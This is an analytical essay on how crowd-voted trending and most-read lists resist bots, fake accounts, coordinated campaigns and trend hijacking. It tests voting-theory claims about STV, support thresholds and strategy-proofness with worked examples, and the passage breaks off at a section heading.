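# How Well Crowd-Voted Recommendations Resist Bots, Spammers and Trend Hijacking, and What Support Thresholds Add

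## How crowd-voted lists work and who tries to manipulate them

A crowd-voted list shows every user the same recommended items, which a website chooses based on what its users post, read, share or rate. Examples include a social network's trending topics and a newspaper's most-read stories. A list with a fixed number of places, K, is called a top-K list, and K is often ten. Because software does the counting, anyone who can produce enough posts or page views can get an item onto the list, even if few people care about it. One proposed defence is a support threshold, the minimum user support an item must have before the site recommends it.

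A higher place on a list attracts more clicks, which gives people a reason to manipulate the ranking. *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 204 Americans saw lists of ten political news articles and picked one from each list. The order of the articles and the numbers of likes and shares displayed beside them were random. The top article drew 17.8% of the clicks and the bottom one 7.8%; the article with the most likes drew 21% and the one with the fewest 7.2%. Because all ten articles were on the list, the experiment measures the benefit of a better place but not the benefit of being listed at all, which is presumably larger. Since likes also attract clicks, a fake vote can bring real clicks on a site that displays its counts, and on a most-read list those clicks count as votes.

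### How a site makes the list

X, formerly Twitter, describes how it chooses trends on a help page, *Trends Recommendations*. Software breaks posts into phrases, such as the names of people and places. It removes swear words and posts from accounts that X does not find credible, such as new accounts with few followers. It then counts how often each remaining phrase appears over several lengths of time, and a statistical formula turns those counts into a score for how "trendy" the phrase is. By default, X then chooses trends for each user by location and interests. A separate tab shows what is popular in a given place without that tailoring, and only that list is crowd-voted.

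X tells users that the number of posts is only one factor in its ranking of trends, that it looks for topics that are popular now rather than over several days, and that it withholds some trends that break its rules. It also merges hashtags (labels, marked with a # sign, that tie a post to a topic) when they concern the same thing. For example, #MondayMotivation and #MotivationMonday can appear as one trend instead of competing with each other for a place.

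Most-read lists on news sites cover different stretches of time. Zamith (2017), in *A Computational Approach for Examining the Comparability of "Most-Viewed Lists"*, recorded the top five stories on the lists of 21 American news organisations every fifteen minutes for two months in late 2014. The St. Paul Pioneer Press counted page views over the past hour, and the New York Times over the past 24 hours. At the Denver Post, nearly 69% of the top five stories were new or had changed position from one hour to the next, compared with about 11% at the Kansas City Star. The time window matters to an attacker because a burst of traffic that would top a one-hour list at a quiet time may be too small to matter in a full day's total.

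### The list as an election

*Equality of Voice* (Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues, 2018) proposed treating all crowd-voted lists as elections that a site repeats at short intervals. The items are the candidates, and a post, a read or a share is a vote. When the interval ends, the K winners go on the list and the next election begins. In the paper's experiments, each election lasted fifteen minutes for Twitter's trending topics and one day for the most-read stories of a Norwegian newspaper. Treating lists this way lets researchers apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, which has many results on how voting rules treat minorities, split votes and dishonest voters.

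The comparison with elections is loose in places. Posting a hashtag counts as a vote for it, even when the post condemns it. There is no list of eligible voters, and a single round may have thousands of candidates. Chakraborty and colleagues also concede that trending topics arrive in a continuous stream, which fixed rounds do not capture. Still, the comparison is useful because anyone applying it to a list has to specify what counts as one vote.

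Under weighted voting every action counts, so a user who posts a hashtag forty times in a round gives it forty votes. Under plurality voting each voter has one vote and the K items with the most votes win; the same user now gives the hashtag one vote, and none to anything else. Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run servers, reports two daily figures for each trending hashtag, and they show part of the difference. In a sample from its documentation, ten accounts had used the hashtag #hola thirteen times. Weighted voting would credit it with thirteen votes, a count of accounts with ten. (A count of accounts is not quite plurality voting, since an account that uses five hashtags still counts once for each of them.)

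With weighted voting, an attacker may need only one account that posts constantly. Limiting each account to a single vote forces the attacker to get more accounts, because extra posts from the same account add no votes.

Silent users take no part in a given round, perhaps because they are asleep or are reading posts without writing any. In the Twitter data of Chakraborty and colleagues, far fewer than one user in a thousand took part in a typical round, so nearly everyone was silent. Ordinary lists ignore these users. Chakraborty and colleagues wanted to count them by using an inferred ranking, an order of preference that the platform computes from a user's past behaviour. For example, if someone follows several football experts, their inferred ranking would place football topics high even if they had never posted.

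### Who the attackers are

Bots, which are automated accounts or programs, can distort a count without anyone intending it. The German technology site heise online reported in *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human* that many bots posing as human readers visited Wikipedia in May and June 2025, and that page views rose markedly until an update to Wikipedia's detection systems exposed them. Such bots often visit to copy articles and inflate the count as a by-product. People can also inflate a count unintentionally. Pew Research Center (2026) excluded the Cleopatra article from an analysis of Wikipedia page views because Google's voice assistant had used Cleopatra as an example query. Pew also excluded every page with less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from mobile devices, a pattern that suggests automated traffic.

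Spammers want attention for something unrelated to what the crowd is discussing, usually a website. They may work alone or share material across many accounts, with or without bots.

Operators of account networks sell votes to anyone who pays. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, runs experiments to test this market. It found that the services were still cheap and easy to buy after the European Union tightened its rules for platforms. X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions that the centre identified, and the other platforms removed less.

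Real people acting on a plan are the hardest case. For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined more than 600 WhatsApp groups that supported India's ruling party, the BJP, around the 2019 general election. Organisers sent the groups a hashtag, a starting time and a link to a document of prewritten posts. The researchers found no sign of payment, and most participants joined only one or two campaigns, which fits volunteers better than hired workers. Of the 75 campaigns they traced, 69 reached the nationwide trends list, and even a perfect bot detector would have left most of those votes in place.

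Two terms apply across these groups. A fake account, called a "Sybil" in the technical literature, is an extra account held by someone who already has one. Coordinated accounts are fake or genuine accounts that follow one plan. Platforms do not forbid either outright. X's rules on manipulation, *Authenticity* (2025), allow one user to run up to ten accounts for different purposes and allow people to coordinate "authentically" in support of a cause. They forbid using several accounts to boost a trending topic. A person can therefore cast several votes on a list that allows one vote per account, even if they registered all their accounts within the rules.

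Manipulation is widespread but hard to measure. X told the British Parliament that it had suspended 465.9 million accounts for platform manipulation and spam in the year to September 2024, and 282.6 million for "Multiple Accounts and Coordination" in the following year. Because the two figures were reported under different headings, the drop does not necessarily mean there were fewer fake accounts. Both figures also leave out the accounts that X missed.

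### What they want

The obvious aim of manipulation is to push an item onto the list. Another is trend hijacking, using a topic that is already trending to spread unrelated or hostile content. *Combating Threats to Collective Attention in Social Media* (Lee, Kamath and Caverlee, 2013) describes a typical case. After the opening ceremony of the 2012 London Olympics, four of the top five YouTube results for a search on the ceremony were videos with Olympic keywords that advertised an unrelated website.

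The remaining aim is to keep an item off the list. An archived version of X's rules bans attempts to "artificially amplify or suppress information", and the current rules forbid filing false reports in large numbers. It is unclear how much such reports can suppress a trend. On its help page, X says that reporting a trend as harmful or spammy can influence the trends shown across the network, but in the engineering overview further down the page, it mentions only that the trend disappears for the user who reported it.

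A support threshold directly counters only the first of these aims. It does nothing against hijacking, because the hijacked topic is already on the list and the hijacker can post about it without needing any votes. It can also make suppression easier, because an opponent can keep a popular item off the list by holding its support just below the threshold, rather than having to raise other items above it.

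### Four kinds of threshold

Support thresholds differ in what they count. The simplest kind requires a fixed number of accounts. Mastodon, for example, does not calculate a hashtag's score until a minimum number of different accounts have used it. Another kind requires a share of the active voters, meaning those who take part in that round. A stricter version requires a share of all users, which is possible only if the platform can attribute preferences to people who have not voted. The last kind requires support from several groups. Community Notes, where volunteers write and rate explanatory notes on X posts, uses this kind. X says a note appears once "enough contributors with diverse perspectives" have rated it helpful. When the groups usually disagree with one another, their joint approval is called cross-group support, and rules that require it are called bridging rules.

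An invented example shows how much the four can differ. A site has a million users, of whom 20,000 are posting at 3 a.m. and 60,000 at 8 p.m. Someone controls 500 of the accounts and has them all post the same hashtag, which nobody else uses.

| Kind of threshold | Rule on the invented site | Support needed | Do the 500 accounts pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of accounts | 300 accounts | 300 | Yes |
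| Share of active voters | 2% of those posting in the round | 400 at night, 1,200 in the evening | At night only |
| Share of all users | 1% of everyone registered | 10,000 | No |
| Support from several groups | 200 accounts in each of two opposed groups | 400, evenly divided | Only if at least 200 belong to each group |

A fixed minimum number of supporters is easy to understand but becomes less effective as a site grows, since 300 accounts may be a large share of users on a small site and a negligible share on a large one. A minimum share of active voters adjusts to the site's size, but it is weakest when the fewest people are active. A rule requiring support from two groups of users depends on how the platform sorts users into those groups and whether an attacker can get accounts into both.

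The same 500 accounts can also push an item off the list. Suppose that at night 405 genuine users, out of 20,000 active, support some other item. It qualifies under the 2% rule, which requires 400 supporters. If the 500 accounts, silent until then, post about anything else, the number of active voters rises to 20,500 and the threshold to 410, so the item drops off the list without losing a supporter. This tactic does not work against the fixed number. It does not change the threshold under the 1% rule either, because the accounts were already registered.

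### The claim of 2018

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed choosing trending topics by the single transferable vote (STV). Voters rank the items, and votes for eliminated items and surplus votes for winners pass to the next choice on each ballot. When n voters fill K places, an item is sure of a place once it reaches the Droop quota, the whole number just above n/(K+1). From this they concluded that an attacker would need at least n/(K+1) bots or compromised accounts to make one topic trend. If n is all Twitter users and K is ten, that is about one user in eleven.

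If the claim holds, an average campaign would fall far short of the quota. Jakesch and colleagues put the number of Indians on Twitter at 34 million, an eleventh of which is about three million, whereas an average campaign in their study had 141 people copying the ready-written posts. Chakraborty and colleagues went further and concluded that STV would make things difficult for "spammers, bots, or trend hijackers". But the quota alone would not stop trend hijackers, because they need no votes.

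A proof can show whether the number follows from the rule and, most importantly, whether an item needs support from one user in eleven to get a place or is merely guaranteed a place with that much support. Proofs can also establish which kinds of dishonest voting a rule prevents from paying off. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter with one ballot can gain by misreporting preferences, and false-name-proof if no voter can gain by casting extra votes through other accounts. A strategy-proof rule may still offer no protection against someone with a thousand accounts. Proofs cannot establish how many accounts an attacker can get.

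Simulated elections apply several voting rules to real posts or reading habits and compare the winners. They can show whether STV would have rejected the items that small, busy groups promoted at the time, but not how those groups would have adapted to STV, because they were trying to beat the old rule. Observing real lists reveals actual attackers and the size of their operations, but a campaign's success against Twitter's own algorithm is not evidence that it would beat STV. Recorded votes come closest to a direct test where a platform publishes them, as X does for Community Notes. Researchers can add or delete a few hundred ratings, run the rule again and count the items that change. This gives a number of accounts to compare with the one in eleven, but only for the rule tested and only if no other voters change their ratings.

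## Proofs about thresholds: how many accounts it takes to force an item onto a list

The figure of one user in eleven goes back to *On Methods of Electing Representatives* (1881), in which the English lawyer Droop worked out how many votes make a candidate "absolutely safe". In his example, 10,000 electors fill nine seats, and each has twelve votes to give to one candidate or divide among several. A candidate with 12,001 of the 120,000 votes cannot lose, because if nine candidates have that many, only 11,991 votes remain for everyone else. If the nine had only 12,000 votes each, a tenth candidate could tie with them.

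The same reasoning works for a list with K places and n votes. If K+1 items each held more than n/(K+1) votes, they would hold more than n votes in total. At most K items can therefore reach the Droop quota, which is just above n/(K+1), so they all fit on the list. Thomas Hare had earlier proposed a larger quota, n/K. *Justified Representation* (2025) points to the case of a single place, where Hare's quota is every voter and Droop's is a bare majority.

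Droop's argument shows that a quota of votes is enough to win, but not that a winner needs that many. Droop wrote that "considerably less" would usually do under the system in his example. In *Thresholds quantifying proportionality criteria for election methods*, Janson (2018) calculates, for each voting rule, the share of votes above which a group is guaranteed a place, and notes that exceeding it is "sufficient but not necessary". For one place out of K, that share is 1/(K+1) under both STV and plurality voting. A site that gives each user one vote therefore already guarantees a place on a list of ten to any item that more than an eleventh of its voters choose. If STV makes an attack harder, it must do so by excluding items with less support than that.

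### A count with 100 voters

Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate STV with 100 voters who rank five items to fill a list with two places. Items 1 and 2 belong to one category and items 3 and 4 to another. Item 5 stands for an extreme opinion, which 22 voters rank first and the other 78 rank last.

| Item | Last choices | First choices | After item 2 drops out | After item 1 passes on its surplus | After item 3 drops out |
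|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 39 (wins) | 34 | 34 |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |
| 4 | 6 | 19 | 19 | 24 | 44 (wins) |
| 5 | 78 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

Under plurality voting, items 1 and 5 win with 30 and 22 first choices. Another 39 voters put an item from the second category first, but they split 20 to 19 between items 3 and 4, so both lose to item 5, which 78 of the 100 voters like least.

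Under STV the quota is 34. No item has 34 first choices, so item 2, which has the fewest, drops out and its nine votes go to item 1. Item 1 now has 39 votes and wins the first place. Its surplus of five votes goes to item 4. Item 3 now has the fewest votes and drops out. Its 20 votes go to item 4, which wins the second place.

The original table records only how many voters put each item in each position, so Chakraborty and colleagues had to assume where the votes would go next. Different transfers could have given the second place to item 3 instead of item 4, but none could have given item 5 a place while 78 voters put it last.

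The result also depends on voters ranking more than one item. If each of the 100 had named only a first choice, items 2, 4 and 3 would have been eliminated in turn without their votes transferring, leaving items 1 and 5, the same winners as under plurality. Posting a hashtag gives only a first choice, so a site that adopted STV would have to get the rest of each ranking some other way.

### Attacking the example

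Suppose someone wants item 5 on the list and opens new accounts that rank it first. The item has 22 votes and the quota is 34, but closing the gap takes more than 12 accounts because each one adds a vote to the item and a third of a vote to the quota. With 12 new accounts, item 5 has 34 votes, but there are now 112 voters and the quota is 38. The item first reaches the quota at 18 accounts, when there are 118 voters and both the quota and the item's vote count are 40.

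With 17 accounts, item 5 has 39 votes and the quota is still 40. Item 2's votes bring item 1 to 39. If item 4 then drops out and its votes go to item 3, the other item in its category, item 3 also has 39. Three items are then tied for two places, and a draw decides which two get them. With 16 accounts, item 5 loses however the votes transfer, because the quota is 39 and the 78 voters who put it last have exactly enough votes to fill both places.

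An attacker who takes over existing accounts needs only twelve, since the electorate stays at 100 and the quota at 34. Chakraborty and colleagues write of "compromised or bot accounts" as if the two were interchangeable, but new accounts enlarge the electorate and so raise the quota.

Their claim holds for item 5, which needs the first choices of about a third of the voters, or n/(K+1) when K is two. Item 3 can need far fewer. In the original count it dropped out with 20 votes, two fewer than item 5. If three fake accounts rank item 3 first and the other assumptions stay the same, there are 103 voters and the quota is 35. Item 2 drops out, and item 1 wins with 39 votes and passes its surplus of four to item 4. Items 3 and 4 now have 23 votes each and item 5 has 22, so item 5 drops out. If at least twelve of its 22 voters prefer item 3 to item 4, which the original table allows, item 3 reaches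 35 and takes second place.

Three accounts, less than 3% of the electorate, have replaced one winner with another. Item 3 ends the count with a full quota of votes, 20 from its own supporters and 12 from people whose first choice was item 5. Chakraborty and colleagues are right that under STV every winner collects roughly a quota when voters rank all the items, but they are wrong to infer that an attacker has to supply the whole quota.

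### What proportionality proves

Proportionality for solid coalitions, a property that STV has whatever the votes, helps show when the claim holds. A solid coalition for a set of items is a group of voters who all rank every item in the set above every item outside it. As *The Expanding Approvals Rule* (2017) stresses, they need not agree on the order within the set. When a rule fills K places from n ballots, the property requires that if a solid coalition has more than ℓ × n/(K+1) members, at least ℓ items from its set win places, or the whole set if the set has fewer than ℓ items. Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, calls this the most important single property of STV.

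The requirement must say "more than" rather than "at least". Chakraborty and colleagues use "at least", but no rule can meet that version, because eleven groups, each with exactly an eleventh of the voters and a different favourite item, would all be entitled to a place on a list of ten.

Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, prove that STV has the property when the quota is the unrounded n/(K+1). A coalition's members rank the items in its set above all others, so their votes stay within the set as long as any of those items is still in the running. Suppose the coalition has more than ℓ quotas of votes, only ℓ items of its set are left, counting both winners and those still in the running, and one of them is about to be eliminated. Each winner has kept at most one quota of the coalition's votes.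 The remaining votes therefore average more than one quota per item still in the running, so at least one of those items has more than a quota and should already have won. This means that no elimination can reduce the set below ℓ items.

The places also cannot run out before the coalition has ℓ winners. If K items have each won with a quota, exactly one quota of votes remains in the whole election, but a coalition with fewer than ℓ winners would still hold more than that, which is impossible.

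With this property, a few lines of algebra give a general bound for an item that no genuine user wants. Let g genuine users all rank the item last, let an attacker's f fake accounts all rank it first, and let there be at least K other items. The genuine users are then a solid coalition for the set of all the other items. If they number more than K quotas, that set must receive all K places and the attacker gets nothing. The condition is

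g > K × (g + f)/(K + 1),

which simplifies to g > K × f, or f < g/K. Below g/K fake accounts, then, the attack always fails. Above g/K, the fake accounts themselves make up more than 1/(K+1) of the electorate. They are a solid coalition for one item, so the rule has to list it. With exactly g/K accounts the result can be a tie, and certainty therefore takes more than g/K.

For a list of ten items, this means more than one fake account for every ten genuine users, or just over an eleventh of all accounts. The 2018 claim is correct for an item that every genuine user ranks last.

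Real counts often round the quota to a whole number, which can move the bound by a few accounts. If one of item 4's voters in the attack with 17 accounts had preferred item 1 to item 3, item 1 would have reached the quota of 40 and kept all 40 votes. That would have left item 3 with 38, and item 5 would have won with 39. Janson considers such effects of little importance in large elections.

Plurality voting offers no comparable protection. If 1,000 genuine users each rank a different item first and all rank the attacker's item last, two fake accounts are enough to give that item the most votes under plurality. STV transfers genuine votes from eliminated items to the remaining ones, so the attacker needs more than 100 accounts to guarantee a place on a list of ten.

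### Items with some genuine support

The bound assumes that every genuine user ranks the attacker's item last. If only h of them do, the coalition that keeps it out consists of those h users. The same algebra then shows that the item is certain to fail only while all the other accounts, genuine and fake, number fewer than h/K. In the example, 78 voters rank item 5 last, and half of 78 is 39. Item 5 already has the other 22 voters, so it needs 18 more to exceed 39. Only five voters rank item 3 last. Half of five is 2.5, which the other 95 voters exceed before any attacker arrives, so the proof gives no guarantee that item 3 will fail.

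The proof holds if all the genuine users rank the same K items, in any order, above everything else, which is a weaker condition than last place. Such agreement is hard to imagine on Twitter, where Chakraborty and colleagues counted at least 3,000 competing hashtags in an average round.

Near-agreement gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose the genuine users outnumber the fake accounts by more than ten to one and rank the same ten items at the top, except that some of them place the attacker's item among the ten. Micha and Kizilkaya prove that under STV a coalition loses at most one place for each outside item that interrupts its agreement in this way. The ten items are still guaranteed nine places, but the attacker's item could take the tenth. They also show that no voting rule can guarantee every group a smaller loss.

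The number of fake accounts needed to force an item with genuine support onto the list therefore depends on how close the count is. Suppose 15 million people vote and the last two items competing for tenth place are 500 votes apart. Between a few hundred and a few thousand fake accounts could reverse their order, depending on how the slightly larger quota changed the earlier transfers. The quota of more than a million votes would not prevent this, because genuine voters would supply nearly all of it.

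An attacker in this position takes a risk, because extra votes for an item can make it lose. Woodall gives an example with 300 ballots, two places and a quota of 100. Item a wins the first place with 120 votes and passes on 20. Items b, c and d then have 64, 66 and 70 votes, so b drops out, and its voters' second choices give the other place to d. If an attacker adds 24 ballots that put d first, the quota rises to 108 and a passes on only 12 votes, which leaves b with 62 and c with 60. Then c drops out, its votes go to b, and b beats d by 113 to 94.

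Item d lost its place because 24 more people voted for it. With 46 more votes, d would have passed the quota and been safe. An attacker whose accounts can't lift an item past the quota needs to know a good deal about everyone else's rankings to be sure that adding more will help. An opponent with the same knowledge could remove d by using 24 accounts to vote for it.

### Whose votes count

The quota depends on who counts as a voter. The Twitter data of Chakraborty and colleagues covered about 15 million users in the United States. If all of them are voters and the list has ten places, the quota is 1,363,637. But only 0.052% of them, about 7,800 people, voted in an average round. If the site counts only those people, the quota is 710.

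The difference is larger for new accounts pushing an item that everyone else ranks last. Most of the topics that Twitter listed had the support of less than 0.001% of users, or fewer than 150 people in the data. With STV among active voters, an attacker would need just over 780 new accounts, several times as many. With STV among all users, the attacker would need just over 1.5 million, nearly two thousand times as many again. Most of the protection that Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to STV therefore comes from their decision to count silent users.

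The second factor is probably too large. The data contained only 1% of American posts, so it must have missed many people who used a hashtag in any given 15 minutes. At the extreme, if each active user posted only once, there would be about 780,000 active voters and the quota would be about 71,000. Even in that case, the quota would be about a twentieth of 1.36 million.

If silent users are counted, the proof also holds only to the extent that the site infers their rankings correctly. If the site infers that a large minority of users might like the attacker's item, that minority no longer counts towards h. Dormant fake accounts also become voters along with dormant genuine ones, unless the site can tell them apart.

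### When a bloc passes the quota

Proportionality for solid coalitions protects every group that is large enough, including groups that a site would rather not promote. Chakraborty and colleagues also wanted their rule to satisfy what they call anti-plurality, meaning that a list should contain nothing that a majority of users dislike. They write that STV satisfies this except for items that at least 1/(K+1) of users prefer, where K is the length of the list. On a list of ten, that threshold is one eleventh of users, or about 9%. If 10% of users put a topic first and the other 90% put it last, STV must list the topic to satisfy proportionality, even though this violates anti-plurality.

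STV does limit how much of the list such a minority can take. If a disciplined bloc makes up 2,000 of 10,000 voters and the list has ten places, the bloc is guaranteed two places but not a third, because its 20% share falls between two elevenths (about 18%) and three elevenths (about 27%). If the other 8,000 voters rank all of the bloc's items last, they also form a solid coalition, which is entitled to the remaining eight places.

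Now suppose that each voter may back ten items with one vote each, as when a website counts every story a reader opens as a vote. All 2,000 members of the bloc back the same ten items. Another item can beat these only if more than a quarter of the other 8,000 voters choose it. If no item gets that much support, the bloc's choices fill the whole list. Organised nominators have exploited this weakness at the Hugo Awards for science fiction.

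| Rule | Places for the bloc if everyone else backs the same ten items | Places for the bloc if everyone else scatters |
|---|---|---|
| STV with full rankings | 2 | 2 |
| One vote per voter | 2, if the bloc divides its votes evenly | Up to 10 |
| Ten votes per voter | 0 | Up to 10 |

When voters have ten votes each, the outcome depends on how well the rest of the electorate is organised. Janson's threshold for this rule is one half. A group with more than half of the voters can take every place, and a smaller group may get none. Droop cites Maryland in 1868, where Republicans won no seats in either chamber with 30,442 votes to the Democrats' 62,356. On a crowd-voted list with thousands of candidates and no parties, ordinary users' votes are much more likely to scatter than to unite, which favours organised groups.

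Raising the quota under STV does not make it harder for the bloc to guarantee itself a single place. Janson proves that the guarantee stays at 1/(K+1) of the votes for any quota from n/(K+1) up to Hare's n/K. A higher quota can even help a party that coordinates its votes. In another of Droop's examples, parties with 360 and 340 voters compete for seven seats. With Hare's quota of 100, the larger party's first three candidates can use up 300 of its votes, leaving 60 for the fourth. If the smaller party divides its votes evenly among four candidates, each has 85 and all four win seats. With Droop's quota of 88, the larger party has 96 votes left for its fourth candidate, and the smaller party does not have enough votes to put all four of its candidates above 96.

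## Proofs about honest voting: what strategy-proofness guarantees

In Droop's example with Hare's quota, the smaller of two parties wins four of seven seats by telling its supporters how to divide their votes. Strategy-proofness concerns a simpler kind of planning, by one voter acting alone. In *Voting by Committees under Constraints*, Barberà, Massó and Neme (2005) call a rule manipulable if, in at least one election, some voter can cast a false ballot while everyone else's ballots stay the same and get an outcome they prefer to the result of voting honestly. A rule is strategy-proof if there is no such election.

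A single exception among all possible elections is therefore enough to disqualify a rule. If a rule passes, its voters don't have to guess. As Wagman and Conitzer (2008) explain in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, each voter does best by being honest, whatever they want and whatever the others do.

Strategy-proofness guarantees only that one person can't gain by replacing an honest ballot with a false one, in an election whose voters and items are fixed. It doesn't cover opening a second account, agreeing on a plan with friends or inventing a new hashtag, so a strategy-proof rule may reward all of these. Fake accounts usually have no reason to cast false ballots anyway, because they rank first the item their owner wants on the list.

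### Why STV is not strategy-proof

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that strategy-proof rules are very rare. In Wagman and Conitzer's statement of the theorem, there are at least three possible outcomes and voters may rank them in any order. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

- it never draws lots;
- every outcome wins under some set of ballots;
- more than one voter's preferences count;
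- no voter can gain by lying.

With only two outcomes, a majority vote is strategy-proof, because a vote against the outcome you prefer can only help the other one.

In a top-K vote, each outcome is a whole list, and preferences over lists are not arbitrary, because someone who prefers item A to item B will normally prefer a list containing A to the same list with B in its place. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to lists, though a later result extends it to them. A single election is enough to show that STV is not strategy-proof.

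Suppose 14 readers of a news site rank four stories for a list with two places. The quota is five, the smallest whole number above 14/3.

| Readers | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Election | Flood | Strike | Football |
| 4 | Flood | Election | Strike | Football |
| 3 | Football | Strike | Flood | Election |
| 2 | Strike | Flood | Football | Election |

The election story wins the first place with exactly five votes, so it has no surplus to pass on. The strike has the fewest votes and drops out. Its two votes go to the flood, which takes the second place with six.

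Suppose that one of the three football fans puts the strike first and football second. The flood still has four votes, but the strike now has three and football only two. Football drops out, its two votes go to the strike, and the strike takes the second place with five. Football loses either way, but by lying the fan gets their second choice instead of their third.

Chakraborty and colleagues write in a footnote to *Equality of Voice* that "STV guarantees strategyproofness only when the preferences are complete". This is wrong, because all 14 readers ranked every story and one of them still gained by lying. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a 1991 paper in which John Bartholdi and James Orlin proved a weaker result, that a profitable lie can be hard to find. The main text describes that result correctly.

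The mistake matters because Chakraborty and colleagues cite preventing strategic voting as a reason to have the site infer a full ranking for every user. Full rankings make STV harder to attack, but a voter can still sometimes gain by voting dishonestly.

### How hard it is to find a profitable lie

The football fan could have found the false ranking by trial and error, since four stories can be ranked in only 24 ways, but ten can be ranked in about 3.6 million. Bartholdi and Orlin studied the general problem of deciding, given everyone else's ballots, whether any ballot would make a particular item win. They proved that this problem is NP-complete under STV, even when there is only one place to fill.

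Answers to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, in this case by adding a proposed ballot and running the count. But no known method finds an answer quickly in every case, and a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for all of them. Bartholdi, on Georgia Tech's *Voting and social choice* page, summarizes the result as a difficulty for an individual who wants to tailor a vote, and notes that plurality voting does not present this difficulty.

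The proof is a worst-case result, so it shows only that some elections are hard to manipulate. Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) object in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* that such elections may be rare. If most elections are easy to manipulate, a strategic voter could usually work out whether to lie. The proof also needs the number of items to grow without limit, because with only a few items a voter can try every ranking.

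In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) tested how often the hard cases arise. Walsh generated millions of single-winner elections, most with up to 128 items and 128 voters. For each election, a program checked whether one more voter, who knew all the other ballots, could make a randomly chosen item win. In some elections the rankings were random, and in others voters tended to repeat earlier voters' rankings. Walsh also sampled real votes, including those of ten teams of scientists who ranked 32 possible trajectories for a NASA spacecraft.

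Almost every case was easy to compute. The best earlier method was guaranteed to multiply its work by no more than 1.62 with each extra item, which allows more than 10²⁶ steps for 128 items. In the elections with random rankings, the work grew by less than 1% per item. With 128 items and 128 voters, Walsh's program took about three minutes on average on a desktop computer of the time. It follows the count round by round and explores two possibilities only when the extra vote would change which item drops out.

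Walsh also found that a single voter had little chance of changing the result unless there were few voters and few items. A lone liar in a large election is therefore fairly harmless. The difficulty of working out how to lie adds little protection, at least in elections of the size Walsh tested. Twitter's rounds, with 3,000 or more competing hashtags, are far larger, so the calculation may be harder there. A voter on Twitter also would not know everyone else's ballot, which may be the greater obstacle.

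STV does compare well with other rules. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2011) simulated elections under eight rules for choosing one winner and found that STV, which he calls Hare, was the least vulnerable to strategic voting. Approval voting, in which voters support as many items as they like and the most-supported item wins, was among the most vulnerable. Chamberlin reached a similar conclusion about STV in 1985, after comparing how often manipulation was possible, how many voters it took and how much they needed to know. These results give a site some reason to prefer STV, but they describe how often lying helps under certain assumptions about voters and don't guarantee that it never will.

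### How many voters a coalition needs

Someone who controls several accounts can act as a coalition. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved results about how large a coalition must be to affect the outcome under scoring rules, in which each voter gives every item points based on its position in their ranking. Plurality voting is the simplest example, with one point for the first choice and none for the rest.

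The critical size for a coalition is around the square root of the number of honest voters. Suppose a million voters each choose between two items by tossing a coin. The gap between the items will typically be about 1,000 votes, the square root of a million. A coalition that adds 100 votes can change the result only if its item is behind by less than that, which happens in about one election in 25. A coalition of 10,000 can make its item win practically every time.

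If each voter instead has a 51% chance of choosing one item and a 49% chance of choosing the other, the expected gap is 20,000 votes, and even a coalition of 10,000 will almost always fail. A large coalition can reliably decide the winner only when the two items are about equally popular.

Procaccia and Rosenschein's theorems make this precise for large electorates with a fixed number of items. If the coalition grows more slowly than the square root of the number of honest voters, its chance of being able to change the winner falls towards zero. This requires only that honest voters decide independently and that each vote has some randomness. If the coalition grows faster than the square root but still becomes a negligible share of the electorate, it can almost always elect any of the items tied for the highest expected score, and no others. This second result also requires every honest vote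 to come from the same probability distribution.

STV is not a scoring rule, but it belongs to a wider family studied in *Generalized Scoring Rules and the Frequency of Coalitional Manipulability* (Xia and Conitzer, 2008). Under these rules, each ballot produces a list of numbers, and the winner depends only on the order of the totals. Xia and Conitzer proved that if a coalition's size is at most proportional to nᵖ, where n is the number of voters and p is less than one half, the chance that it can manipulate the election is at most proportional to nᵖ⁻¹ᐟ². For a coalition that grows as the fourth root of the number of voters, this limit halves each time the number of voters grows sixteenfold. They also proved a result for coalitions that grow faster than the square root. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2013) describes it as the counterpart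 of earlier proofs that such coalitions can almost always elect whatever they like. The coin example suggests that coalitions have this power only when no item is clearly more popular than the others.

Walsh's experiments with STV are consistent with this. When everyone in a coalition cast the same ballot, a coalition about the size of the square root of the number of honest voters could elect a randomly chosen item about half the time. With 128 honest voters, that is about 11 people, although a guaranteed win would take a majority. These elections had as many items as honest voters, so a typical item had only one first-choice vote, and 11 more gave the coalition's item a very large early lead.

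For the 15 million users in the Twitter data, the quota on a list of ten is about 1.36 million, while the square root is about 3,900. An attacker who wants to decide between two nearly tied items may need a number closer to the square root. However, the theorems give only rates of growth, and they concern elections with one winner and a fixed number of items, so 3,900 should not be treated as an estimate.

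They also assume that voters act independently, which is a poor description of Twitter. Chakraborty and colleagues rejected one method of inferring rankings because users influence one another and many hashtags are related. When people copy each other, the gaps between items tend to be wider than independent random votes would produce, and a coalition may need many more votes to close them.

If an attacker's accounts exceed the quota and all rank the same item first, that item wins whatever the other ballots contain. The attacker doesn't need to calculate anything or learn how others will vote. Chakraborty and colleagues introduce their figure of n/(K+1) accounts as an example of how NP-completeness protects a list, but the figure is unrelated to NP-completeness, which can only hinder attackers who have too few accounts to win outright.

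Even those attackers may face only modest difficulty. Under scoring rules, they can follow a plan from Procaccia and Rosenschein that requires no search. Everyone in the coalition ranks the chosen item first, and members take turns ranking each rival last. Less is known about STV. Walsh's earlier paper, *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009), left open whether a coalition's best plan is hard to compute in practice, and the later experiments cover only coalitions whose members all vote the same way.

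### Support thresholds can be strategy-proof

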